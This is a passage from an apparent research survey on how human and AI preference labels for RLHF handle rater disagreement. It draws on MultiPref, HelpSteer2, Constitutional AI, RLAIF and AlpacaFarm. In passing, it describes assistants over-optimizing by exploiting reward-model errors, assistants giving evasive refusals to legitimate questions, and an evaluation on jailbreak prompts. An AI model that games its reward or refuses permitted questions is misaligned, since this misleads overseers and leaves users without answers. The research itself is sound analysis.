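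InstructGPT's screening may not have narrowed the pool of raters much. The separate group that agreed 77.3 percent of the time came from the same hiring companies but had taken no screening test, and it preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the screened raters did. The hiring companies' pools may already have been narrow, since the raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

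### Ties and strength of preference

Several teams asked raters how strongly they preferred an answer, which could have preserved some information about close calls. Stiennon and colleagues collected confidence ratings on a nine-point scale but trained the reward model only on which summary the rater preferred. They used the confidence ratings to choose among trained reward models. For each rater, they found the confidence level above which labels should match the researchers' choices 80 percent of the time, and tested the models only on labels above that level. This excluded many of the comparisons that raters had found difficult.

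Nakano and colleagues used a five-point scale but merged "much better" with "better" before training. They kept ties as soft labels of 50 percent. Anthropic's researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. The InstructGPT instructions encouraged raters to mark ties when two answers seemed about equally good, but the researchers dropped the ties before training.

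Dropping ties makes the remaining preferences look stronger. Suppose that on a large set of similar pairs, 40 percent of raters prefer A, 20 percent prefer B and 40 percent see no difference. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, A wins 60/40 and the fitted reward gap is 0.41. Without the ties, A wins 67/33 and the gap is 0.69.

Even a complete record of how strongly a person prefers one answer would not replace several raters, because the reward gap between two answers is zero both when one person is indifferent and when the public is evenly divided. Using either answer is reasonable when the person is indifferent, but it is a poor way to handle public disagreement over a moral question.

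### Training on a group's different opinions

Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, made disagreement part of the task. Participants wrote their opinions on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter model then drafted statements that the group might accept, and participants rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers trained the model to write the statements that the group as a whole was expected to approve of most, given its members' written opinions.

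More than 70 percent of the time, participants preferred these statements to those of models that had only been given instructions in a prompt. They preferred them to the best opinion written by a person more than 65 percent of the time. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input, those members were more likely to reject the resulting statement, so the individual opinions had affected what the model wrote. A single majority opinion could not have replaced them as input.

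OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated, is a partial exception because it has several ratings per item, which researchers can use to estimate a label distribution. A developer who merges the ratings into one ranking before training would lose that distribution.

### What an AI labeler could take away

Most comparisons in these pipelines had only one label, so they recorded no split between raters for an AI labeler to erase. But an AI labeler could still remove the variety that came from spreading the work over many people. Anthropic's results suggest that some of this variety reached the reward model. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were well calibrated on raters' choices, although good calibration doesn't show that a model predicted how raters would split on each pair.

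The number of raters limits how much variety a dataset can contain. In the WebGPT project, 56 contractors took part, but the five most active produced about half the data. If those five split their half evenly and the other 51 did the same, the pool had about as much variety as 18 equally active raters. When each person has a fixed preference and the population splits 70/30, a random pool of 18 will typically miss the true share by 11 points, no matter how many comparisons each person labels. Replacing such a pool with one AI labeler loses less variety than replacing a broad sample of the public would.

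Developers who fully automate labeling also lose a chance to discover that a task is ambiguous. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, which revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The raters also discussed difficult comparisons in a shared chat room. Running an AI labeler several times on the same pair measures how consistent the labeler is, but doesn't show whether people would disagree. To find that out, a developer could send a small share of comparisons to several people, as Ziegler and colleagues did with 5 percent of their queries.

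## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: why raters disagree about chatbot answers

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are two collections of chatbot answers from 2024, with at least three raters for each pair of answers. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes from both and used them to study why people prefer different answers, and whether reward models and AI judges can distinguish pairs that raters disagree on from pairs they agree on.

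### How the two datasets treat disagreement

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built MultiPref to learn which comparisons need a person and which an AI labeler can handle. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) reports that a reward model trained on about 37 percent human labels and 63 percent GPT-4 labels scored higher on the RewardBench benchmark than one trained on human labels alone. Each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs of answers has four human labels, two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Raters could call a tie or mark their preferred answer as slightly or significantly better. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, trains on one randomly chosen label per pair to imitate common practice, and ignores ties, which make up 26 percent of the labels.

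*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, for which about 1,000 American raters scored individual answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The difference between a rater's scores for two answers shows which one the rater preferred. Three raters scored each answer, and if their scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored it too. Nvidia kept only the three scores that agreed most. It then dropped the pairs whose remaining scores differed by more than two points, about 10 percent of the data. Together with other quality checks, these rules removed about half of the ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, partly because of clearer guidelines, as measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones.

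The rules can make a divided panel look unanimous. If the first three raters give an answer 4, 4 and 0, and the two extra raters give it 4 and 0, Nvidia keeps the three 4s. The dataset then shows full agreement on an answer that two of five people gave the lowest score. The rules also treat differences in strictness as disagreement. If a generous rater gives two answers 4 and 3 and a harsh one gives them 1 and 0, both prefer the first answer, but their scores for each answer are three points apart.

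Wang and colleagues knew that some of the differences reflected individual preferences, and chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise. Their largest reward model scored 92 percent on RewardBench, the highest result at the time. But every RewardBench item has one designated better answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model recognizes pairs that raters disagree on. The original HelpSteer2 release contained only average scores, as Xu and colleagues note. Nvidia has since published the individual ratings, including those for the excluded pairs, and researchers have tested whether AI judges can predict these disagreements.

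### What the raters disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues call a pair of answers "diverging" if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater saw more than a slight difference. By this definition, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The figures are hard to compare because the rating scales and panel sizes differ. These small panels also miss some disagreement because they are often unanimous by chance.

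The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair can fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
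| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, while the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a request to imitate a database program that can reasonably be read in two ways. One model described itself in the first person as a robust, scalable server, and the other displayed the prompt where a real server waits for commands.

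MultiPref has more disagreement over refusals, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences, rather than rater errors, cause most of the disagreement. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. Three of the researchers independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). The last category covers faults in the answers that some raters may have missed or minded less. There is no category for careless clicks, so a rater who chose at random between the two necklace answers would appear to have a strong preference about length.

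### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, and tested them on new pairs of answers. The table shows the average share of raters that the MultiPref models predicted would choose the favored answer.

| Type of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
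| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% |
| Each answer had a rater who found it significantly better | 82% | 69% |

Training on every label lowered the model's confidence by similar amounts on every kind of pair, much as label smoothing would. Both models were less confident about ties than about agreed pairs, so they had learned something about which answers are equally good, but not which answers divide people. One possible reason is that tied answers resemble each other, while diverging pairs often differ in obvious ways, such as length, that a reward model learns to favor or penalize. On HelpSteer2, the models were slightly less confident about diverging pairs than about agreed ones (72 versus 75 percent when trained on majority labels).

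The researchers also tested whether a small reward gap could identify pairs of answers that divide raters. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair that divided raters has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair they agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5. The standard reward models trained in the study scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, although they picked raters' preferred answers 65 to 68 percent of the time. Two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

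### Hidden context and Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is, which instructions they followed and the day of the week. They prove that when such context is present, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, and that ranking can contradict the majority.

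In one of their examples, 60 percent of raters value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent of raters value answer B at 3. The other 10 percent, who all value A at 0, value B at 1. Everyone values answer C at 2.

| Answer | Average value | Share preferring it to each rival | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 2.8 | 40% over A, 90% over C | 65% |
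| C | 2.0 | 40% over A, 10% over B | 25% |

Most raters prefer A to either rival, and A has by far the highest average value, but B has the highest Borda count. If raters compare each pair equally often, the fitted rewards are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. The reward model then predicts that 54 percent of people prefer B to A, but 60 percent prefer A. Without C in the dataset, it would have ranked A first. When raters disagree, the reward model's ranking therefore depends partly on which other answers they saw.

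*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, connects this to a weakness of Borda count, which can reject a candidate who would beat every other candidate head-to-head. The survey also cites a limit to the comparison with voting, since an election has a fixed list of candidates while a language model can write endless variations of an answer. The ranking does not always go wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, standard training ranks answers by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to the value of every answer.

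In general, no training method can recover average values from comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters in one population value answer B 3 points above answer A, and the other half value it 1 point below, so B is better by 1 point on average. In a second population, half value B 1 point above A and half value it 3 points below, so B is worse by 1 point on average. Both populations split 50/50 when they vote between A and B, so their votes can't distinguish the two cases.

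### Adding a variance to the reward

A single score per answer also can't separate an indifferent population from an evenly split one, since both produce equal rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a model that gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which represents how much raters differ about its value. The predicted preference is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

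where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the means are equal this gives 0.5 for any σ, so simple votes for A or B still don't reveal how divided raters are about that pair. The model has to infer σ from how the answers do against clearly better or worse ones.

Zhang and colleagues added ties and preference strength to the model. In their version, a rater who values the two answers within 0.5 points of each other calls a tie. A difference of 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one. For two answers with equal means and independent values, the model predicts 92 percent ties and almost no significant preferences if σ is 0.2 for both. If σ is 2, it predicts 14 percent ties, with 30 percent of raters significantly preferring A and another 30 percent significantly preferring B. Because the two populations now produce different labels, a model can learn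 to distinguish them.

They also trained the model to match the full split of votes, and accounted for the fact that a rater who likes one answer tends to like a similar one. On MultiPref, the new model reached an AUROC of 0.615, about 0.16 above the standard model trained on majority labels, and picked preferred answers equally well. The earlier mean-and-variance model had reached 0.549, with much lower accuracy at picking answers. On HelpSteer2, the new model scored 0.582, below the 0.648 reached by a model that predicted the share of raters giving each of the five scores. These are gains, but a detector with an AUROC of 0.615 still ranks a pair of answers that raters agreed on above one they disagreed on almost four times in ten.

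Zhang and colleagues suggest using such a model to find divided pairs and handle them separately, which would cost less than hiring several raters for every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues found another use for the variance. They trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but they left out which criterion each rater had used. A standard model preferred the harmful answer for 25 percent of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving). Their mean-and-variance model did so for 31 percent when it ranked answers by their means, but for 20 percent when it ranked them by the low end of each distribution. Ranking by the low end penalized answers that were helpful but harmful, because their scores had a wide spread. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons by 2 points.

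### An AI judge on the same pairs

Zhang and colleagues also gave the pairs to an AI judge that could pick a winner or call a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8 percent of diverging pairs and 73.1 percent of agreed ones, but in 42.6 percent of pairs that most raters had called a tie. Like the reward models, the judge gave different results when raters were indifferent but not when they were divided. The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2, where it picked a winner in 57 percent of diverging pairs and 65 percent of agreed ones.

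The judge may be right to pick a winner when raters are divided, since one answer may still have a majority, but its choices followed a troubling pattern. When raters disagreed about whether a model should have complied or refused, the judge picked the compliant answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. When both answers refused, one that plainly stated it could not comply lost 71 percent of the time. On vague prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while answers that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.9.

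These preferences can affect published rankings of chatbots. The researchers used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an AI judge. In 21, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge favored the compliant answer every time. In six, one model asked for clarification, and it lost five times. A model whose developer deliberately chose a cautious policy would score lower for it. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, which would make the rankings fairer, but those benchmarks would no longer measure how models handle such prompts.

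### Answers without a stable preference

Other researchers doubt that raters' disagreements reflect preferences at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot. In PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president, they found 44 cases in which one person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater saw "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times in reply to "Hello" and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

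The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no real preference, and another 14 to raters forming a preference from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions don't show how common instability is, because all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with. In a wider set of 683 comparisons between the same rater's scores for nearly identical items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of comparisons.

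Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority label changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also rated harm about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters make prompts look safer than they are. But someone who rates almost everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may also have removed lenient people with real opinions. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the filter would improve a reward model.

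They also describe a kind of disagreement that repeat tests would miss. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will be consistent, but they will be answering different questions. Clearer instructions would fix this, while a model of individual tastes would only preserve the confusion. Some of the disagreements about length and technical level in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 could have this cause.

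In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested how much disagreement depends on the format of the question. They had 33 computer science students label 720 items from Anthropic's data, with two students per item. Each student labeled an item twice, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two answers. The same student's labels in the two formats agreed with a kappa of 0.50. Two different students using the same format reached about 0.40, so students agreed with themselves only slightly more than with each other.

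The items that divided the students also changed with the format. The overlap was 0.25, where 1 means that exactly the same items divided students in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format. But part of the mismatch comes from counting large differences in the scores for a single answer as disagreement. A strict and a lenient student could therefore disagree in the scoring task but choose the same answer in the comparison. Because no student repeated the same format, the study also can't separate the effect of the format from students changing their minds.

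AI labelers also disagreed with each other on mostly different items than people did. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, small even for 2025. Pairs of models agreed with each other more than people did, and the items they disagreed on had an overlap below 0.07 with the items the students disagreed on.

### Close calls as training data

A pair can also split raters because the two answers are about equally good. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) studied such pairs in the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Raters split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries and voted 22 to 0 on another. Gooding and Mansoor made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, using only comparisons with more than one rater. The sets contained the comparisons with the highest agreement,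 those with the lowest, a mix with agreement levels like those of the whole dataset, and a random sample.

The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced the least accurate. The mixed model's scores correlated better with expert ratings than the high-agreement model's did on how well organized a summary was (0.54 against 0.35) and whether it covered the important content (0.74 against 0.51). The high-agreement model did better on whether a summary stuck to the facts in the source (0.75 against 0.35). Gooding and Mansoor think that pairs with an obvious winner teach a model superficial signs of quality, and that it needs some closely matched pairs to learn finer distinctions.

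The study covers one task, and the random set was too similar to the mixed one to add much of a comparison. Still, the result suggests that discarding every high-disagreement pair can remove useful training data even when the disagreement isn't about values. Gooding and Mansoor propose generating and labeling the obvious comparisons automatically so that people can spend their time on the difficult ones.

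## Constitutional AI: how one model produces the preference labels

In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels showing which answers were harmful. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and a language model applied them. Crowdworkers still judged which answers were more helpful.

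The method has two stages. In the first, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers to provocative prompts, and the researchers train an assistant on the rewritten answers. The second uses comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning as before, but an AI labeler makes the comparisons about harm.

### From two answers to a label

The assistant from the first stage writes two answers to a prompt meant to provoke bad behavior. Bai and colleagues had 182,831 such prompts; people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote the rest. The AI labeler receives the conversation, one of 16 principles drawn at random, and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). Under one principle, the labeler chooses the answer that is less harmful and more like something "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Several solved examples come before the question, and the labeler's input ends with "The answer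 is:".

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researchers take the probabilities of (A) and (B) and rescale them to add up to 1. If (A) has a probability of 0.42 and (B) has 0.18, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other continuations, the soft label is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

Each prompt produced one comparison. The researchers trained a reward model, which they call a preference model, on these 182,831 harmlessness comparisons and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by humans. The AI labeler therefore supplied 57 percent of the labels, including all of those about harm.

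### What a soft label preserves

Soft labels gave much better results than hard labels, which assign 1 to the favored answer and 0 to the other. Soft labels keep the reward gap finite and let the reward model learn that some pairs are closer than others.

The variation left in the labels is the labeler's own uncertainty, and one can't tell from a label of 0.6 what caused it. The two answers may be equally good, the principle may not fit the case, or the labeler may have misread the conversation. The uncertainty may also reflect disagreement among people. The labeler in this version was a pretrained model with no training on human preferences, and it had learned from text by many writers, so its probabilities might be more even where those writers disagree.

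Bai and colleagues suspect that soft labels worked because they were fairly well calibrated. They tested calibration on pairs of answers that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked themselves, 221 from an earlier project and 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Good calibration on these pairs means that the labeler's confidence matched how often it favored the answer the researchers had ranked first. The test included no ratings from the public, so it doesn't show how the public would have split on any pair.

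Crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier project had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, so an assistant trained on their labels would reply "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content" when asked why so many prisoners are Black and Brown. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that engages with such questions and explains any objections, and in some of the new test pairs they ranked an evasive answer below a harmless and helpful one. A labeler could be perfectly calibrated on those pairs while disagreeing with the earlier crowdworkers.

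Another test left out contested cases by design. To see whether models could recognize harmful behavior, the researchers used 254 conversations that both the crowdworker involved and an independent reviewer had given the lowest or highest possible harm score. This is a sensible test of basic competence, but it doesn't measure how well models judge conversations that people disagree about.

A developer may want a fixed policy on harm instead of a poll of raters. Bai and colleagues argue that a short list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of human labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarize. The list is also easier to change, since a new policy doesn't require new human labels. But the labeler also applies the policy to pairs that would have divided human raters, and the dataset doesn't show which pairs those were.

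Crowdworkers rated the assistants trained on AI labels as less harmful than those trained on human labels. But the crowdworkers who made the original training labels had judged only harm, while the new evaluators were also told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favored the assistants trained on AI labels. As in Anthropic's earlier project, each evaluator wrote their own half of the conversation, so the evaluation couldn't show where people disagreed.

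### Sixteen principles and one reader

Drawing a principle at random for each comparison adds a second source of variation, somewhat like giving each comparison to a different rater. Suppose that on a large set of similar pairs, 11 of the 16 principles lead the labeler to give answer A a probability of 0.9, and the other five lead it to give 0.1. The average label is 0.65, and the fitted reward gap is 0.62. If the labeler used one of the 11 principles for every comparison, the gap would be 2.20. Random selection therefore reduces the gap where the principles conflict but doesn't change it where they agree.

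Bai and colleagues found that the reward model behaved more robustly with random principles than with a single one, though they describe this as a qualitative impression and give no figures. They also reworded some principles because assistants trained for too long became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts. Three of the 16 principles discourage answers that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending. Those three would tend to count against a long lecture on the wrongs of shoplifting, while a principle for choosing the more "family-friendly" answer might favor it.

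The principles are still much less varied than a group of people. Fourteen of the 16 mention harm or ethics, so many of them cover nearly the same thing. The researchers chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. The same model also interprets all of them. For example, one principle calls for the answer least likely to offend "a socially-aware audience". Raters in India and the United States might imagine different audiences, but a single model will tend to apply the same interpretation each time.

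A single comparison cannot show that principles conflict, just as a single human label cannot show that raters disagree. The researchers could have identified the pairs on which the principles conflict by applying all 16 to each pair and counting how often the model chose each answer, although people may disagree about different pairs.

### Written reasoning and the 40 to 60 percent clamp

In another version, Bai and colleagues had the labeler reason in writing before it answered, starting from "Let's think step by step". Reasoning had made large models noticeably better at picking the answer that the researchers ranked first. But the reasoning usually ended by stating which answer was better, and the labeler then gave that answer a probability close to 1, so the soft labels became almost hard.

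The researchers responded by clamping the probabilities, which means replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. A range of 0.2 to 0.8 helped slightly and a range of 0.4 to 0.6 helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results. This changed a label of 0.99 to 0.6 and a label of 0.02 to 0.4. Since the labeler was nearly always close to certain, almost every comparison received a label of either 0.4 or 0.6.

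Under the Bradley-Terry formula that Liu and colleagues give, a label of 0.6 corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. For a labeler that is always nearly certain of the majority's answer, the table compares the reward gap from its labels with the gap that people's votes would support.

| How people would split | Reward gap fitted to their votes | Reward gap fitted to the clamped label |
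|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 99/1 | 4.60 | 0.41 |

The clamped label matches human opinion only for pairs on which people split 60/40. It overstates agreement when people are evenly divided and understates it when they are nearly unanimous. Like label smoothing, clamping treats clear and ambiguous items alike.

Some variation can still survive across many similar pairs. If the labeler favors A on 70 percent of them, because different principles or details change its choice, the average clamped label is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and the fitted gap is 0.16. Unclamped hard labels would give a much larger gap of 0.85. But 0.16 is still below the 0.41 for pairs on which the labeler always favors A, so a reward model could learn for which kinds of pair the labeler's choices vary.

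The clamp probably helped by limiting how strongly the rewards could push the assistant. Assistants trained without it learned to give more extreme answers. With a penalty of τ = 0.1 for drifting from the starting model, a label of 0.99 would in theory multiply the favored answer's starting odds by about 10²⁰, while a label of 0.6 would multiply them by about 58. The two answers in many pairs may also have been about equally good, since the same assistant, already trained to avoid harm, wrote both. Labels near 0.5 would suit such pairs better than labels near 1.

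The two versions also used different labelers. The pretrained model gave the labels without reasoning, but the researchers switched to an assistant they had trained on human preferences about helpfulness for the labels with reasoning, because it wrote better explanations. They attribute the extreme probabilities to the reasoning, which is plausible because the labeler had just named its choice. Preference tuning may also have contributed, since it can narrow the range of opinions a model expresses. Separating the two effects would require testing the same model with and without reasoning.

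Instead of clamping the labels, Bai and colleagues could have sampled several chains of reasoning for each pair and averaged the results. If three out of five favored A, the label would be 0.6, reflecting how the model's answers split on that pair. They averaged five samples on their own test questions, which slightly improved accuracy. Doing the same for the training labels would have meant generating more than 900,000 explanations.

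### Averaging over the order of the answers

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared assistants trained on AI labels with ones trained on human labels for summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The main labeler was the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, which had been trained to follow instructions but not with reinforcement learning on preferences. Like Anthropic, the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the two options, here "1" and "2", and trained the reward model on the resulting soft labels.

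They also showed each pair to the labeler twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results. On summaries, the order changed the largest model's preference in 18 percent of pairs, usually in favor of the answer shown first. It changed the smallest model's preference in 56 percent, almost always in favor of the answer shown second.

Averaging the labeler's probabilities over both orders removes most of this position bias, but it also creates soft labels that look like disagreement. If the labeler gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever summary comes first, summary A gets 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, for an average of 0.5. Two equally good summaries would also get 0.5. A developer could tell the cases apart by keeping both probabilities, but the average alone doesn't show that the labeler's preference changed with the order.

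Lee and colleagues converted the labeler's soft labels into plain choices before measuring its agreement with people, so 0.51 and 0.99 counted the same. For summaries, they also used only comparisons in which the human rater was highly confident. With the best prompts, the labeler matched the human choice 78 percent of the time on these summaries, 69 percent on helpfulness and 72 percent on harmlessness. Averaging over several sampled explanations lowered agreement, whereas Bai and colleagues had found a small gain. Neither result shows whether averaging brought the labels closer to the split among people, because both teams scored the labeler on whether it picked one designated answer.

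Human evaluators liked the two kinds of assistant about equally on summaries and helpful dialogue, where the one trained on AI labels won 50 and 52 percent of direct comparisons. In harmless dialogue, evaluators rated 88 percent of its answers harmless, compared with 76 percent for the assistant trained on human labels. On new human choices about helpfulness, the reward model trained on human labels predicted the preferred answer 76 percent of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 68 percent. Lee and colleagues consider a gap natural because the human training labels and the test labels came from the same source. Still, the AI labels had lost some information about what these raters preferred, which the assistants' average win rates didn't show.

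Win rates can also hide disagreement among evaluators, since a rate of 50 percent can mean that they are indifferent or that they are evenly split. Three people ranked each set of answers, with no ties allowed, and their agreement was reasonably high (0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1). An even split into two opposed camps is therefore unlikely, but smaller groups could still have had different preferences.

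Lee and colleagues also tried a method with no separate reward model. The labeler rates a single answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. An answer with a 50% chance of scoring 2 and a 50% chance of scoring 8 averages 5, the same as an answer certain to score 5. The assistant is trained only on this average, not on the labeler's full distribution.

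Low cost is a major attraction of AI labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling a pair in both orders cost about 6 cents at GPT-4's prices at the time, less than a tenth of the cost of a human label. At that price, labeling one pair under each of Anthropic's 16 principles would cost about a dollar, roughly as much as one or two human labels.

### What Anthropic discloses in 2026

Anthropic kept using AI-made comparisons after the 2022 paper. Willison (2024) quotes a June 2024 post in which the company described training Claude's character this way. Claude wrote several answers to each message and ranked them by how well they fit a list of traits, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. Researchers checked how each trait changed the model's behavior, but no person ranked the answers.

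The current method appears to use rankings as well. According to Anthropic's January 2026 post *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data for later models, including "rankings of possible responses". Carlsmith (2026), one of the constitution's lead authors, said in a talk that "creating and grading training data" is a more important use of such documents than giving a model instructions. Carlsmith was not speaking for Anthropic.

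Anthropic's post doesn't report how many of these rankings there are, what question the labeler answers, or how often repeated rankings of the same answers differ. A plain ranking records only the order of the answers, so if Anthropic stores nothing else, it loses even the labeler's own uncertainty, which the 2022 soft labels preserved.

The constitution has also changed in a way that could affect how much the labels vary. The previous version was a list of separate principles, while *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) explains its reasoning at length and generally favors good judgment over strict rules. If the labeler reads the same long document for every comparison, drawing principles at random no longer adds variation. But a document that relies on judgment can be read in more than one way, so repeated runs might differ more than they would under a strict rule. Published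 results from repeated runs would settle this.

People still compare answers for Anthropic. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's training and safety, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of Anthropic's crowd workers and includes synthetic data from other models among the training sources. Its description of training data and crowd work doesn't show how many preference labels come from people and how many from models, or how often the people or the models disagree among themselves. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of the models Anthropic released in June as undisclosed.

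In its January post and in the system card's account of training, Anthropic does not report how much judgments of any item varied, either among its crowd workers or across repeated AI labels. Anthropic may record disagreement internally, and other companies may publish more.

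## AlpacaFarm: replacing one AI annotator with a varied pool

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues simulated crowdworkers with language models so that researchers could compare training methods cheaply. The simulated labels had to lead researchers to prefer the same methods as human labels would, so the team checked how much the simulated labels varied as well as how often they matched human ones.

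### A single GPT-4 prompt

The team first used one GPT-4 prompt as its only labeler. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65 percent of the time, and a fourth crowdworker did so 66 percent of the time. By that measure, GPT-4 could replace a person. The crowdworkers were a narrow group, because the team had hired only the 16 of 34 applicants who agreed with the team on more than 70 percent of test questions, and later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time.

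The researchers then measured variance, which they defined as how often one label differed from the majority of three others from the same source. It was 0.35 for the crowdworkers and 0.1 for GPT-4. They had set GPT-4 to answer identical inputs identically, so its variance probably came from changes in the input, such as the random order of the two answers.

Like an agreement coefficient, this variance is an average over all pairs, so simulated annotators can match the human figure while disagreeing on different pairs than the human annotators do.

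### Thirteen annotators and a coin

To add variety, Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated annotators. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in format and in the solved examples they included, and two told GPT-4 to prefer long or short answers. (Later pools gave models demographic descriptions instead.)

ChatGPT often failed to choose, for example by replying "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences". The simulation needed a choice, so the researchers made words such as "Neither" and "Both" less likely in its output. Those replies might have helped identify pairs where the choice was a matter of taste.

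The pool's variance was 0.26, still below the human figure. For training, the researchers also replaced a random half of the labels with coin flips. Half of the coin flips match the original label by chance, so this reversed 25 percent of the labels and raised the variance to 0.43.

### When more optimization makes answers worse

A reward model imperfectly estimates what people like. Training an assistant to earn higher rewards improves its answers at first. Eventually the assistant exploits the reward model's mistakes, and people like its answers less even though the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization.

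Dubois and colleagues looked for it by training for more steps and generating more answers to each prompt, keeping the one with the highest reward. They tracked the win rate, the share of comparisons the assistant won against Davinci003.

| Source of training labels | Variance | Did the win rate eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.1 | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt, with random flips | not reported | Yes |
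| 13 simulated annotators | 0.26 | No |
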